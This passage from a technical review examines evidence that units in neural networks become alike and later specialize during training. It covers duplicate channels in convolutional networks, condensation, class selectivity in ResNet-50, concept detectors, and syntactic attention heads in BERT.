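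The condition also comes from a continuous-time approximation of stochastic gradient descent. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) uses the same approximation and notes that it has the same invariant sets as the discrete algorithm. This match supports the claim that identical units stay identical, but it does not establish when nearly identical units move toward each other under the discrete algorithm.

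Near copies can also persist without any attraction. A ReLU unit has a slope of either 0 or 1, so two units with equal outgoing weights get the same update to their incoming weights whenever both are on or both are off. Only inputs that switch on one unit but not the other can separate them. If one input in a million does so, the first will appear after about 8,000 training steps on average with batches of 128. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) uses the probability of drawing such inputs to bound how long separation takes. Near copies in a trained network are therefore weak evidence of attraction unless earlier checkpoints show that they were once further apart.

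### Duplicate channels in VGG-16 and ResNet-18

Chen and colleagues looked for such merging in two standard image classifiers. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections, on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, which has skip connections, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units would have complicated the search for copies.

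For each pair of channels in a layer, they computed the normalized distance

$$\mathrm{dist}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{2\,\|w_i-w_j\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2+\|w_j\|^2}.$$

The measure is 0 for identical vectors and 2 for orthogonal ones. For vectors of equal length, it equals $2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. Unlike cosine similarity, it also distinguishes parallel vectors of different lengths, which is appropriate here because rescaling a GELU unit changes what it computes.

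The channels of a layer were sorted into clusters by their incoming weights, and the distances between their incoming weights and between their outgoing weights were plotted in that order. In several layers, the same large blocks of near copies appeared in both plots. The similarity of the outgoing weights matters because unequal outgoing weights could drive the copies apart again.

The merging happened during training. In layers with many duplicates, the distribution of distances between pairs developed a peak near 0 as training went on, while the distances in layers with few duplicates quickly concentrated around 2.

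To count independent channels, Chen and colleagues first removed those whose weights had nearly vanished, with incoming and outgoing norms below 10 percent of the largest in the layer. They then joined each remaining channel's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and counted near-identical vectors as one channel. They describe the cutoff both as a normalized distance of 0.1, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.95 for vectors of equal length, and as a difference of 10 percent of the vectors' length, which corresponds to 0.995. Both cosines are far above the chance baseline for vectors with hundreds or thousands of weights.

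Chen and colleagues present the fraction of independent channels in graphs, without numerical counts. In VGG-16, the fraction dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. If both layers needed about the same number of independent channels, doubling the width would by itself halve the fraction. In ResNet-18, the fraction went up and down from layer to layer. They attribute this to the skip connections, which make it harder for channels to become identical because the channels that feed into them through the skip connection must be identical too.

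The fraction of independent channels is a poor measure of merging on its own, since it also falls when channels die. In a layer of 512 channels, the fraction is 50 percent if half of them have died and the rest are all different, but also if all 512 are active and form 256 identical pairs. The plots of pairwise distances are better evidence that channels merged.

### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

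Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent channels after 100,000 steps, as the noise explanation predicts. But the training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and could produce the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. Momentum makes each gradient act over many steps, which here increases the effective learning rate tenfold. At a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay then removes 0.05 percent of a weight per step. Even without noise, any difference between two channels that doesn't affect the loss shrinks to 0.7 percent of its original size within 10,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same reduction takes 100,000 steps. After a fixed number of steps, a network trained at a higher learning rate has therefore undergone both more noise and more weight decay.

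Weight decay also explains why near copies have similar outgoing weights. If two channels have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the network's output. Outgoing weights of 2 and 0 therefore give the same output as 1 and 1. Weight decay reduces the sum of squares, which is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it moves the outgoing weights toward equal values.

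*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) gives evidence for such an effect in four-layer fully connected networks trained on rescaled MNIST images. With ordinary weight decay, training led to low-rank solutions, in which the units vary in only a few independent ways. Removing the permutation symmetry of the hidden units counteracted this, and the difference in accuracy between networks with and without the symmetry was largest when weight decay was strong or the inputs were small. The result is about low rank, not exact copies of units, but it shows that symmetry and weight decay together can make a layer redundant.

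Changing the batch size gives a cleaner test of the noise explanation, because it changes the noise without changing the weight decay per step. Smaller batches should act like higher learning rates and leave fewer independent channels, but in the experiments the number of independent channels changed in complicated ways. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because their equations don't account for each epoch using every image once, rather than drawing images independently, or for the noise added by random changes to the images.

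Their experiments with wrong labels give more support to the noise explanation. They kept the learning rate fixed and gave a random part of each batch incorrect labels, and more incorrect labels left fewer independent channels. This result is still not decisive, because wrong labels also weaken the signal that distinguishes useful channels, which would make it easier for weight decay to merge them. There is good evidence that channels merge during training, but it remains uncertain how much of the merging comes from gradient noise.

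### Merging while the loss is flat

The timing of the merging bears most directly on the predicted signature. Chen and colleagues trained both networks at a learning rate of 0.1 and saved checkpoints after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had leveled off by the first checkpoint, but the fraction of independent channels kept falling from each checkpoint to the next.

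The loss was flat, as on the theory's plateau, but the network had already learned to classify images and its channels were becoming more alike. Units therefore do not always go from symmetry to specialization. The network could still have passed through the predicted sequence in its first few hundred steps and begun merging channels later.

Chen and colleagues also continued training from each checkpoint at a reduced learning rate of 0.01. Final test accuracy was higher when they had waited longer before the reduction. They explain this with a teacher–student model whose units have no activation function, so the student and teacher each reduce to a single matrix. The student learns its matrix as a set of separate components, each with a signal strength in the training data. Noise holds a component at zero if its signal is below a threshold proportional to the learning rate. After the learning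 rate drops, components with signals above the new threshold can grow, and those with the strongest signals start growing first. Weak components, which mostly reflect errors in the training data, have less time to grow, so the student generalizes better.

If merged channels behave like these components, some of them should separate after the learning rate drops, and the loss should fall as they separate. That would be a late version of the predicted signature, caused by a change in the training procedure. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because they counted independent channels only before the drop. Counting them every few hundred steps afterward would show whether useful channels separate or the network improves with the channels it already has.

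### Condensation from small starting weights

Units can also become alike at the very start of training. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, by Xu, Zhang and Zhou, uses the term condensation for the tendency of units in a layer to form groups with similar outputs. One of its examples is the MNIST network with 32 filters from the previous section.

As in Saad and Solla's model, small weights give all units nearly the same slope. In a two-layer network with the activation function $\tanh$, whose slope at zero is 1, the output is also almost zero at first, and the average updates for unit $i$ become

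$$\Delta J_i\propto a_i\,v,\qquad \Delta a_i\propto J_i\cdot v,\qquad v=\mathbb E[y\,\xi],$$

where $y$ is the target and $\xi$ the input. Every incoming weight vector changes only along the common direction $v$. Its component in that direction grows exponentially while the rest stays as it was, so all units end up parallel or opposite to $v$.

When a unit has 784 random weights, the component of its weight vector along $v$ is about 1/28 of the vector's length. That component must grow roughly 280-fold to become ten times as long as the rest, giving a cosine of 0.995 with $v$. The weights have to start very small for this to happen before the network's output becomes large enough to change the updates.

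Opposite directions are equivalent for $\tanh$ units, as they are for error-function units, so the whole layer acts like a single unit. Saad and Solla's units approach this state on the symmetric plateau. Other activation functions can produce more groups at this stage. With $x\tanh x$, which is flat at zero, the units gather along two pairs of opposite directions.

The groups can later split. In one experiment in the overview, a network with 100 ReLU units and starting weights of around 0.0001 learned a one-dimensional function made of straight segments. The units first aligned with a few directions, and the number of directions increased as training continued. The overview describes this growth as typical, because a network needs more distinct units to fit the remaining detail.

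For the same task, Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained networks of several widths 50 times each and recorded how long the loss stayed near each value. The loss plateaued at similar values across widths, as expected if each group of identical units acts as a single unit. Splitting one unit of a narrow network into two with the same incoming weights, and with outgoing weights that add up to the original ones, leaves the output unchanged. If the gradient was zero before the split, it is still zero afterward.

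Together, these observations cover most of the predicted signature: units become alike, the loss pauses, and the number of groups grows. But the overview plots the groups and the pauses separately, so it does not establish that the loss dropped when a group split. Groups also do not have to split. In work by Chistikov, Englert and Lazic, cited in the overview, a ReLU network learned a target consisting of a single unit. The network's units aligned and never separated, presumably because the target required only one role.

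The evidence from convolutional networks is more limited. In the MNIST network, which also uses $\tanh$, the filters tended toward two opposite directions, so the layer may have had little more than one role even at the end of training. The network still reached 97.62 percent test accuracy, which suggests that the later layers could do most of the computation needed to classify the digits. Training used the full data set at every step, so batch noise cannot explain the similarity between filters.

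The starting weights in that experiment had a standard deviation of about $10^{-8}$, tens of millions of times smaller than a common choice for filters with nine weights. The overview also shows similar filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but much less similar ones in the first. It compares filters only in the finished network, so they could have become alike early through condensation or late through noise or weight decay. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) uses the cosine between filters to find ones that can be merged to make networks smaller, but this does not show when the filters became similar.

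Initial condensation is not universal either. In the limit of infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, the overview distinguishes a regime with condensation from one in which the incoming weights barely move, so the units neither condense nor specialize. A network with $m$ units falls into the second regime if its outgoing weights start at a size of $1/\sqrt m$, a common choice. The predicted order from symmetry to specialization therefore depends on the scale of the starting weights, not only on the data.

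According to the overview, dropout can produce condensation from weights of ordinary size. This seems to conflict with ConstNet, where dropout separated identical channels. ConstNet may have needed only a tiny amount of dropout to break the exact tie between channels, after which the loss gradient could drive them apart. With heavier dropout, a network benefits more from having several units that can replace each other when one is missing.

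### Overlapping units and skip connections

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, propose that skip connections help in deep networks partly because they make units differ from one another, whereas units that do the same job slow learning. They tested this in fully connected networks, but the argument also applies to the channels of a convolutional network.

When two units have identical incoming weights, the network cannot learn their outgoing weights separately, since only the sum affects the output. Orhan and Pitkow call this an overlap singularity. Earlier analyses of networks with two hidden units showed that learning slows down near these singularities, even when the units are only partly alike. A skip connection adds the output of a different lower unit to each of the two, so their outputs differ even if their adjustable weights are equal. This works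 only if the lower units differ. In ConstNet, all the channels below were also identical, so the skip connections could not separate the units above.

Orhan and Pitkow measured overlap as the average correlation between the incoming weights of units in the same layer. They trained 100 networks without skip connections on CIFAR-100, each with 30 layers of 128 units, and compared the ten that learned fastest with the ten that learned slowest. The slow networks had more overlap, as they did on two other image datasets. However, the units in the slow networks also had smaller weights and more strongly related activations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of overlap. Slow learning could also have caused the overlap.

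Overlap was measured with and without skip connections only in small networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The networks with skip connections had less overlap and slightly better accuracy. For networks with 20 layers, the comparison instead used an estimate of how many directions in weight space have almost no curvature, which is a sign of redundant weights. Early in training, the networks without skip connections had the most such directions and learned slowest.

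To test whether differences between units improve training, Orhan and Pitkow gave the units of a network without skip connections different random target biases and penalized deviations from them. This improved training accuracy, while an ordinary penalty that pulled all biases toward zero did not. But the settings they selected weaken the evidence that differences between units caused the improvement. On CIFAR-10, the targets varied considerably, with a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.96. On CIFAR-100, the mean was 0.91 and the standard deviation only 0.03. Such similar targets can hardly have separated the units, so the benefit there probably came from positive biases that kept more units active.

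In another experiment, Orhan and Pitkow varied the skip connections. Each unit received a weighted combination of the outputs below, and they made these combinations either mutually orthogonal or increasingly similar. Training accuracy fell as the combinations became more similar, even when they designed the connections so that gradients did not vanish in the lower layers. This rules out vanishing gradients as the explanation. But similar combinations also make it harder to pass distinct information upward, which could slow learning without affecting the units' adjustable weights.

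These results support the theory's claim that similar units slow learning. They do not show the predicted sequence, because Orhan and Pitkow average the overlap over units, layers and networks and do not link a split between particular units to a drop in loss. Skip connections may make the sequence less likely in modern convolutional networks, since they give channels different inputs from the start.

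Orhan and Pitkow associate similar units with poor training, while Chen and colleagues associate them with better test accuracy. The findings are compatible because they concern different stages of training. Early on, duplicates leave the network with fewer distinct units for fitting the data. Once the network fits the data well, this can limit how much it also fits errors and accidental details in the training set. Orhan and Pitkow suggest that redundancy may help generalization once training performance levels off.

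## Class selectivity of channels during ResNet-50 training

Comparing weights shows which channels duplicate each other, but not what they respond to. Class selectivity measures how much more strongly a channel in an image classifier responds to one class of images, such as dogs, than to the others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked it in ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with skip connections, as the network learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Selectivity rose throughout the network during the first epoch, then fell in all but the last group of layers. The early rise doesn't show that different channels specialized in different classes, since they could all become selective for the same one.

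### The class selectivity index

For each channel, Ranadive and colleagues averaged the activation over all positions in an image and then over all images of a class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over the remaining classes, the class selectivity index is

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}.$$

A channel with a mean activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of $(3-1)/(3+1)=0.5$. The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class and 1 for a channel that responds to only one. Rescaling a ReLU channel does not change its index.

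Even a channel with no class preference scores above 0, because one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes always has the highest average activation. The index in this study comes from 50,000 validation images, or 50 per class. If a channel's activation does not depend on class and varies between images with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the class averages have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 14 percent, of the mean. The highest of the 1,000 averages is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an index of $0.46/2.46\approx0.19$.

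Channels that are rarely active score much higher. If a channel responds equally strongly to 50 random images and not at all to the other 49,950, its index is above 0.9, because a class containing just one of those 50 images has an average activation about 20 times that of the other classes. Selectivity could therefore rise just because channels become active on fewer images. Recomputing the index with shuffled class labels would show how much of the rise this explains, but Ranadive and colleagues don't report this baseline.

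### The rise and fall of selectivity

The layers of ResNet-50 form four successive modules, numbered 4 to 7, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 output channels per layer, respectively. Ranadive and colleagues trained ten networks for 90 epochs from different random weights. Average selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. It then dropped in modules 4, 5 and 6 over the next three to five epochs before slowly leveling off, but stayed high in module 7, which feeds the final class scores.

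Class selectivity settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5, 0.4 in module 6 and 0.7 in module 7. The lowest of these values are not far above 0.19, the score of a channel that ignores class, so the early modules may end training with little real class preference.

To see the rise, Ranadive and colleagues also saved ten checkpoints per epoch, one after every 1,000 batches of 128 images. Selectivity rose after about 2,000 batches, a fifth of the way through the first epoch, and was strongest within the first few thousand. With only one checkpoint per epoch, they would have seen the decline but not how quickly selectivity had risen. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this measurement inside the first epoch.

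The early peak in selectivity depends on the network. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, smaller versions of the same design, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, although every module ended at about the same level as in ResNet-50. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the rise may be weaker because the smaller networks have fewer layers and channels.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, found that class selectivity also increases with depth in a trained VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers. For each channel, they counted the classes $M$ among the 100 images that activated it most strongly and used $(100-M)/99$ as the index. A random set of 100 images would contain about 95 classes and score 0.05. About 5 percent of the channels in the third layer were quite selective. In the fifth layer, more than half had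 an index above 0.6, meaning that their top images came from about 40 classes or fewer. Because this index ignores weaker responses, its values are not comparable with those for ResNet-50. It was also measured only after training, so it cannot show whether selectivity peaked earlier.

### Ablation at different epochs

Earlier studies had found that trained networks can lose many selective channels with little effect on accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues asked whether this was also true early in training. At a series of epochs, they disabled more and more channels in one module, either starting with the most selective or in random order. They rescaled accuracy at each epoch to a range of 0 to 100 to compare the damage across epochs.

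In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective channels first did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the damage from random removal stayed about the same throughout training. This difference was less clear in module 5. The network seems to rely more on its selective channels while selectivity is high.

In these three modules, selective channels were more important early in training than late, but at every epoch removing them first did less damage than removing channels at random, possibly because a highly selective channel barely activates on most images, so disabling it changes little. Selective channels were more important than the average channel only in module 7, where this held throughout training.

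The rescaling also affects how to read the result, because a drop in accuracy from 20 to 10 percent counts the same as a drop from 70 to 35 percent.

These ablations do not test whether selective channels duplicate each other, because the order of removal does not depend on which class each channel prefers. A better test would disable all channels that prefer dogs, first one at a time and then together, and record the accuracy on dogs. If the channels are duplicates, disabling them together should lower accuracy by much more than the sum of the separate drops, as in the two-unit example.

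### Suppressing selectivity from the start

Ablation changes a network only after it has learned. To intervene during learning, Ranadive and colleagues used a penalty that Leavitt and Morcos had introduced in 2020. It changes the training loss to

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the chosen modules. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses selectivity and a positive one promotes it. They applied the penalty to modules 4, 5 and 6 but not to module 7, where selectivity is useful for the final decision.

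Applying the penalty with $\alpha=-20$ from the start of training removed the early peak in selectivity and significantly lowered training and validation accuracy. When the same penalty began at any epoch from 1 to 5, the network did almost as well as an unpenalized one. If selectivity matters in these modules, it therefore matters mainly during the first epoch, although the peak lasts longer.

The effect depended on the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha=-1$, the starting time made little difference. At $-5$, starting immediately was somewhat worse, and at $-10$ and $-20$ it was much worse.

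Ranadive and colleagues call the early emergence of selective channels essential to successful training, but in their longer runs, a network that missed the early peak in selectivity was only delayed. It was penalized for selectivity during the first four epochs and had recovered by epoch 20. A network penalized for the first 60 epochs never caught up.

The penalty may also cause harm unrelated to selectivity. A network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a classification loss of $\ln 1000\approx6.9$. If average selectivity is 0.3, a penalty with $\alpha=-20$ adds 6, nearly as much as the classification loss. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to make channels respond equally to everything, which discards information before the network has learned to use it. After an epoch of training, discarding that information would raise the classification loss more.

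Two further results fit this explanation. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the penalty again did more harm when applied from epoch 0 than from epoch 5, even though modules 4 and 5 of those networks have no early peak to suppress. In ResNet-50, promoting selectivity during the first epochs also lowered accuracy, even with $\alpha=1$ for a single epoch. Ranadive and colleagues infer that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity. But any strong penalty at the start of training might have the same effect. Comparing the selectivity penalty with an equally strong one on an unrelated property would help to distinguish the two explanations.

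Suppressing the class selectivity of individual channels also led the network to predict a few classes too often during the early epochs, as did promoting it.

### A shortcut in a nearly linear network

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective channels appear early because the untrained network is nearly linear. Its layers act much like a single layer, so they can all learn crude class preferences at the same time. Skip connections pass the preferences of early channels to later layers, which use them as a shortcut to the class scores. On this account, the selectivity that remains in the early modules at the end of training is left over from this stage.

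The evidence for the proposed shortcut is the CKA similarity between layers. Across six networks, module 4 was very similar to module 7 and to the final layer during the first few epochs, and much less similar afterward. This fits the shortcut, but CKA does not measure linearity. For example, if the activations in two layers vary mainly with the brightness of the image, their CKA can be close to 1 even if the layers between them are strongly nonlinear. A more direct test would fit a linear function of the image to the network's outputs at each checkpoint and measure how much it explains.

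The account also leaves open why losing the shortcut should hurt. Ranadive and colleagues say that the mechanism remains to be understood.

In Saad and Solla's model, the nearly linear stage is also the stage at which hidden units learn the same thing, but there all outgoing weights are fixed at 1. A classifier has one output per class, and a channel's update depends on its outgoing weights to all of them. In a simplified network whose channels feed straight into the class scores, the update for channel $i$ while the slopes are equal is

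$$\Delta J_i\propto\sum_c a_{ic}\,e_c\,\xi,$$

where $a_{ic}$ is the weight from channel $i$ to class $c$ and $e_c$ is the error in the output for that class. Channels with different outgoing weights are pushed toward different classes from the first step, even though the network is linear. The shortcut could therefore consist of many detectors for the same few classes or of detectors for many different classes, and the selectivity index cannot distinguish them.

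### Concept detectors over training

Other studies track which visual concept a channel detects, rather than how strongly it prefers a class. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had marked the location of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each channel, they selected the 0.5 percent of image positions with the strongest activation. They divided the area where this selection overlapped a concept by the total area covered by either. A channel counts as a detector if this ratio exceeds 0.04 for some concept, and its label is the concept with the highest ratio. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different labels among its detectors.

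The number of unique detectors comes closer to measuring a division of labor than average selectivity does, because 100 units that all detect dogs count as one. It also depends on how information is distributed across individual units. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of a 256-unit layer, the number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent, although the layer still contained the same information.

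The rotation also raises a difficulty for the theory. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of this work, reports that when the layers above were retrained from new random weights, accuracy reached 51.9 percent with the original units and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. A deep network can classify almost as well when its concepts are spread over many units, whereas Saad and Solla's student can reach zero error only if its units match the teacher's one by one. Training may commonly give single units distinct roles that a low loss does not require.

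Bau and colleagues followed the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, as it learned to recognize 205 kinds of places. Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 iterations, shortly after the end of the first epoch (2.4 million images in batches of 256). Some units settled earlier; in the extended version of the paper, one already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Two others first detected roads, then switched to cars and airplanes. In general, though, the researchers found no sign that units had to detect textures or materials before they could detect objects.

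Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, describe a different sequence in ResNet-18. They placed each channel in a space of word meanings, at a weighted average of the concepts that matched its activations. After one epoch, the channels of the last module were clustered near words for textures. By epoch 10, many had spread out toward objects and scenes. The channels that Khan and colleagues tracked individually kept their positions for the last 30 epochs.

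The clump may have a simpler cause, even though this looks like the predicted change from shared to separate roles. If no concept matches a channel much better than the others, the weights are nearly equal and the channel lands near the average of all concepts, so channels without any role end up close together. When Khan and colleagues changed a setting to make the weights more equal, even the channels of a fully trained network clustered in one region. This may also explain the difference from AlexNet, since Bau and colleagues do not label a unit until its match with a concept passes the threshold.

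Khan and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with a reward for having at least one channel close to each concept. Accuracy rose from 47.5 to 48.3 percent, well beyond the variation between runs. In ResNet-50, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points, which is within that variation. Covering more concepts may improve accuracy somewhat, but the reward could also have improved it by supplying information about the concepts.

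The most useful numbers on how roles spread over time come from *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022). They placed units close together if the same images activated them most strongly, then computed the differential entropy of the positions, which increases as the units spread out. In VGG-16, the entropy was 1.10 at epoch 0, then 1.90, 2.06 and 2.09 at epochs 5, 21 and 207, the checkpoints with training accuracies closest to 25, 50 and 75 percent. About 80 percent of the increase had occurred by the time training accuracy was about 25 percent. Four checkpoints are too few to show whether this early increase was gradual or abrupt.

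When Park and colleagues trained VGG-16 with too high a learning rate, the entropy fell from 1.48 to −1.80 between epochs 12 and 13. With natural logarithms, this means the spread of the units shrank about 27-fold in each dimension. Accuracy collapsed, and almost all units in the last convolutional layer came to respond to image backgrounds. In InceptionV3, accuracy and entropy fell and later recovered together. Similar roles among units accompanied poor performance in these runs, but an excessive learning rate could have caused both.

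Park and colleagues also tested whether the changes in units were useful. They replaced the activations of some units with those from an earlier checkpoint and measured the effect on accuracy. Reversing the quarter of changes they rated most important for a class reduced accuracy more than reversing a random quarter. Reversing the quarter they rated least important sometimes improved accuracy. So only some of the differentiation between units during training is specialization.

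More recent work finds increasing selectivity in other kinds of network. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. The number of features specific to one ImageNet class rose from 70 at epoch 1 to 259 at epoch 100, 401 at epoch 200 and 461 at epoch 300. Their share of all active features rose from 8 to 33 percent, mostly before epoch 100. Each feature can combine many units, so these counts do not show whether single units became more selective. *TopK Language Models* (2025) reports a related trend for text, with the most selective units responding to a narrower range of words and meanings as training continues.

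### Selective channels with the same role

To see why selectivity is not a measure of divided work, consider two channels and four classes.

| Roles of the two channels | First channel's mean on dog, cat, car, truck | Second channel's mean on dog, cat, car, truck | Selectivity of each | Correlation between the two sets of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
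| Different classes | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Features shared by classes | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0.29 | −1 |

The first two pairs have the same selectivity, but only the second pair's channels detect different things. The third pair's channels also detect different things, perhaps fur and wheels, although their selectivity is lower. The drop in selectivity after the first epoch of ResNet-50 training could therefore reflect either less specialization or, if channels that first detected whole classes switched to features shared by several classes, more specialization.

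Several channels in a trained network can detect the same class. A ResNet-18 that Khan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 15 channels in its last module that detected dogs, 11 that detected cars and 10 that detected cats. Many of its class detectors were already present by epoch 10. Some channels that detect the same class may be near copies of each other, like the duplicate channels that Chen and colleagues found. Others may have the same label but respond to different parts of a dog.

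Distinguishing these cases requires measuring either how preferred classes are spread across channels or how much pairs of channels overlap. Nobody seems to have published either measurement for early ResNet-50 training. The unique-detector counts and Park and colleagues' entropy are the nearest measures of spread over time, but both use concepts or top images rather than preferred classes.

*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) measures pairwise correlations over training in other networks, linking units whose activations correlate above a fixed threshold. The links are weakly organized before training, then grow and later diminish, matching the rise and fall in similarity that the theory predicts. But the summary measures of the links do not identify which units separate, and correlated units may have different roles.

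Researchers could run a first test in ResNet-50 with the checkpoints that Ranadive and colleagues saved every 1,000 batches. For each layer, they could count the different classes that channels prefer, correlate the channels' class averages, and plot both against the training loss. If 256 channels chose their preferred classes at random, they would cover about 226 of the 1,000 classes. A much smaller number would suggest that channels share roles. The untrained network is a better baseline than random choice, though, because its channels may all respond most to the brightest class. If the prediction holds, channels will share preferences while the loss is flat, and the number of preferred classes will jump as the loss drops. If the jump takes fewer than 1,000 batches, even these checkpoints are too far apart to time it.

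## Syntactic attention heads and a sudden loss drop in BERT

Grammatical relations are a ready-made list of possible roles for attention heads, because linguists have marked which words depend on which in many texts. In BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, some heads start to track these relations quite suddenly during training, and the loss drops steeply at the same time. This resembles the predicted signature, but the usual score counts only the best head for each relation, so it can't show whether the heads were alike beforehand.

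### Masked words and grammatical parents

During training, BERT predicts a randomly hidden 15 percent of the tokens in a text from the rest. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. Unlike GPT-2, which uses only earlier tokens, BERT uses the tokens on both sides of a hidden one, so its heads can attend in both directions.

In a dependency analysis, every word in a sentence except one has a parent, the word it modifies or completes. In "Hungry birds eat small seeds", *hungry* depends on *birds* and *small* depends on *seeds*. *Birds* and *seeds* depend on *eat*, as its subject and object, and *eat* has no parent.

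Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, use the term syntactic attention structure for the tendency of some heads to specialize in such relations. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied duplicate channels.) They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score, the share of words whose grammatical parent receives a head's greatest attention. The score builds on a probe from *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). If $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives from word $i$ to word $j$, the probe links word $i$ to

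$$\hat\jmath_h(i)=\arg\max_{j\neq i}\ \max\big(\alpha^h_{ij},\,\alpha^h_{ji}\big),$$

the word with the strongest attention to or from it. Let $n_R$ be the number of words that have relation $R$ to their parent, and $n_R(h)$ the number of those that head $h$ links correctly. The score is

$$\mathrm{UAS}=\frac{\sum_R\max_h n_R(h)}{\sum_R n_R},$$

so each relation can use a different head.

Suppose head A attends from *hungry* to *birds* with weight 0.7, from *small* to *seeds* with 0.6, from *birds* to *eat* with 0.3 and from *seeds* to *eat* with 0.2. Head B attends to *eat* with weight 0.6 from *seeds*, 0.5 from *birds*, 0.3 from *hungry* and 0.2 from *small*. All other weights between different words are below 0.1.

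| Word | Parent | Relation | Link in head A | Link in head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | birds | adjective | birds | eat |
| birds | eat | subject | hungry | eat |
| small | seeds | adjective | seeds | eat |
| seeds | eat | object | small | eat |

Each head links two of the four words correctly, which is 50 percent. The score is 100 percent because it uses head A for adjectives and head B for subjects and objects. Head A gets *birds* wrong because the probe ignores direction, so the strong link between *hungry* and *birds* counts for both words, even though only one of them can be the other's parent.

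A fairly high score doesn't require any grammar. In this sentence, a rule that links every word to the next one would be right three times out of four. Choosing the best head also raises the score by chance. BERT-base, the standard version, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and *The Stem Cell Hypothesis* (2021) likewise selects the best of them for each label it tests. If all heads picked words at random in 20-word sentences, each would be right about 5 percent of the time. The best of 144 independent heads would typically reach 30 percent on a relation with 10 examples, but only about 7 percent on one with 1,000. Common relations dominate the total, so selection alone cannot produce a large jump.

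### The jump at about 20,000 steps

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base from three random seeds on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps cover about 13 billion tokens. They analyzed only the first 300,000 of a planned million steps because training did not stay numerically stable for every seed after that.

They computed the attachment score on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents with marked dependencies. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has an acceptable sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and an unacceptable one, such as the same sentence with "himself" in place of "themselves". To score a sentence, they hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT gets a pair right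 if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing would give 50 percent.

In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score jumped as this drop began, then leveled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy started to climb during the second part of the drop. Chen and colleagues call the two turning points the structure onset and the capabilities onset, and locate each at the step $t$ that maximizes

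$$\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big],$$

where $f$ is the score and $\Delta$ a fixed number of steps. Suppose a score is 10, 12, 35 and 40 percent at steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000. With $\Delta=5{,}000$, the expression is $23-2=21$ at step 20,000 and $5-23=-18$ at step 25,000, so the onset is at 20,000, where the rise begins. Every curve has a sharpest bend, even a gentle one, so an onset is not by itself evidence of a sudden change. The better evidence is that nearly all of the rise in the attachment score fell within a short window in each of the three runs.

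The jump remained when Chen and colleagues measured the amount of attention on the correct word instead of using the original score. That score could exaggerate the suddenness because it counts a word as correct as soon as its parent gets slightly more attention than any other word. The jump also remained when, instead of counting steps, they measured training progress by the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, or the approximate length of the path the weights had traveled. A burst of unusually large updates therefore doesn't explain it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different architecture or better training settings might make the transition gradual.

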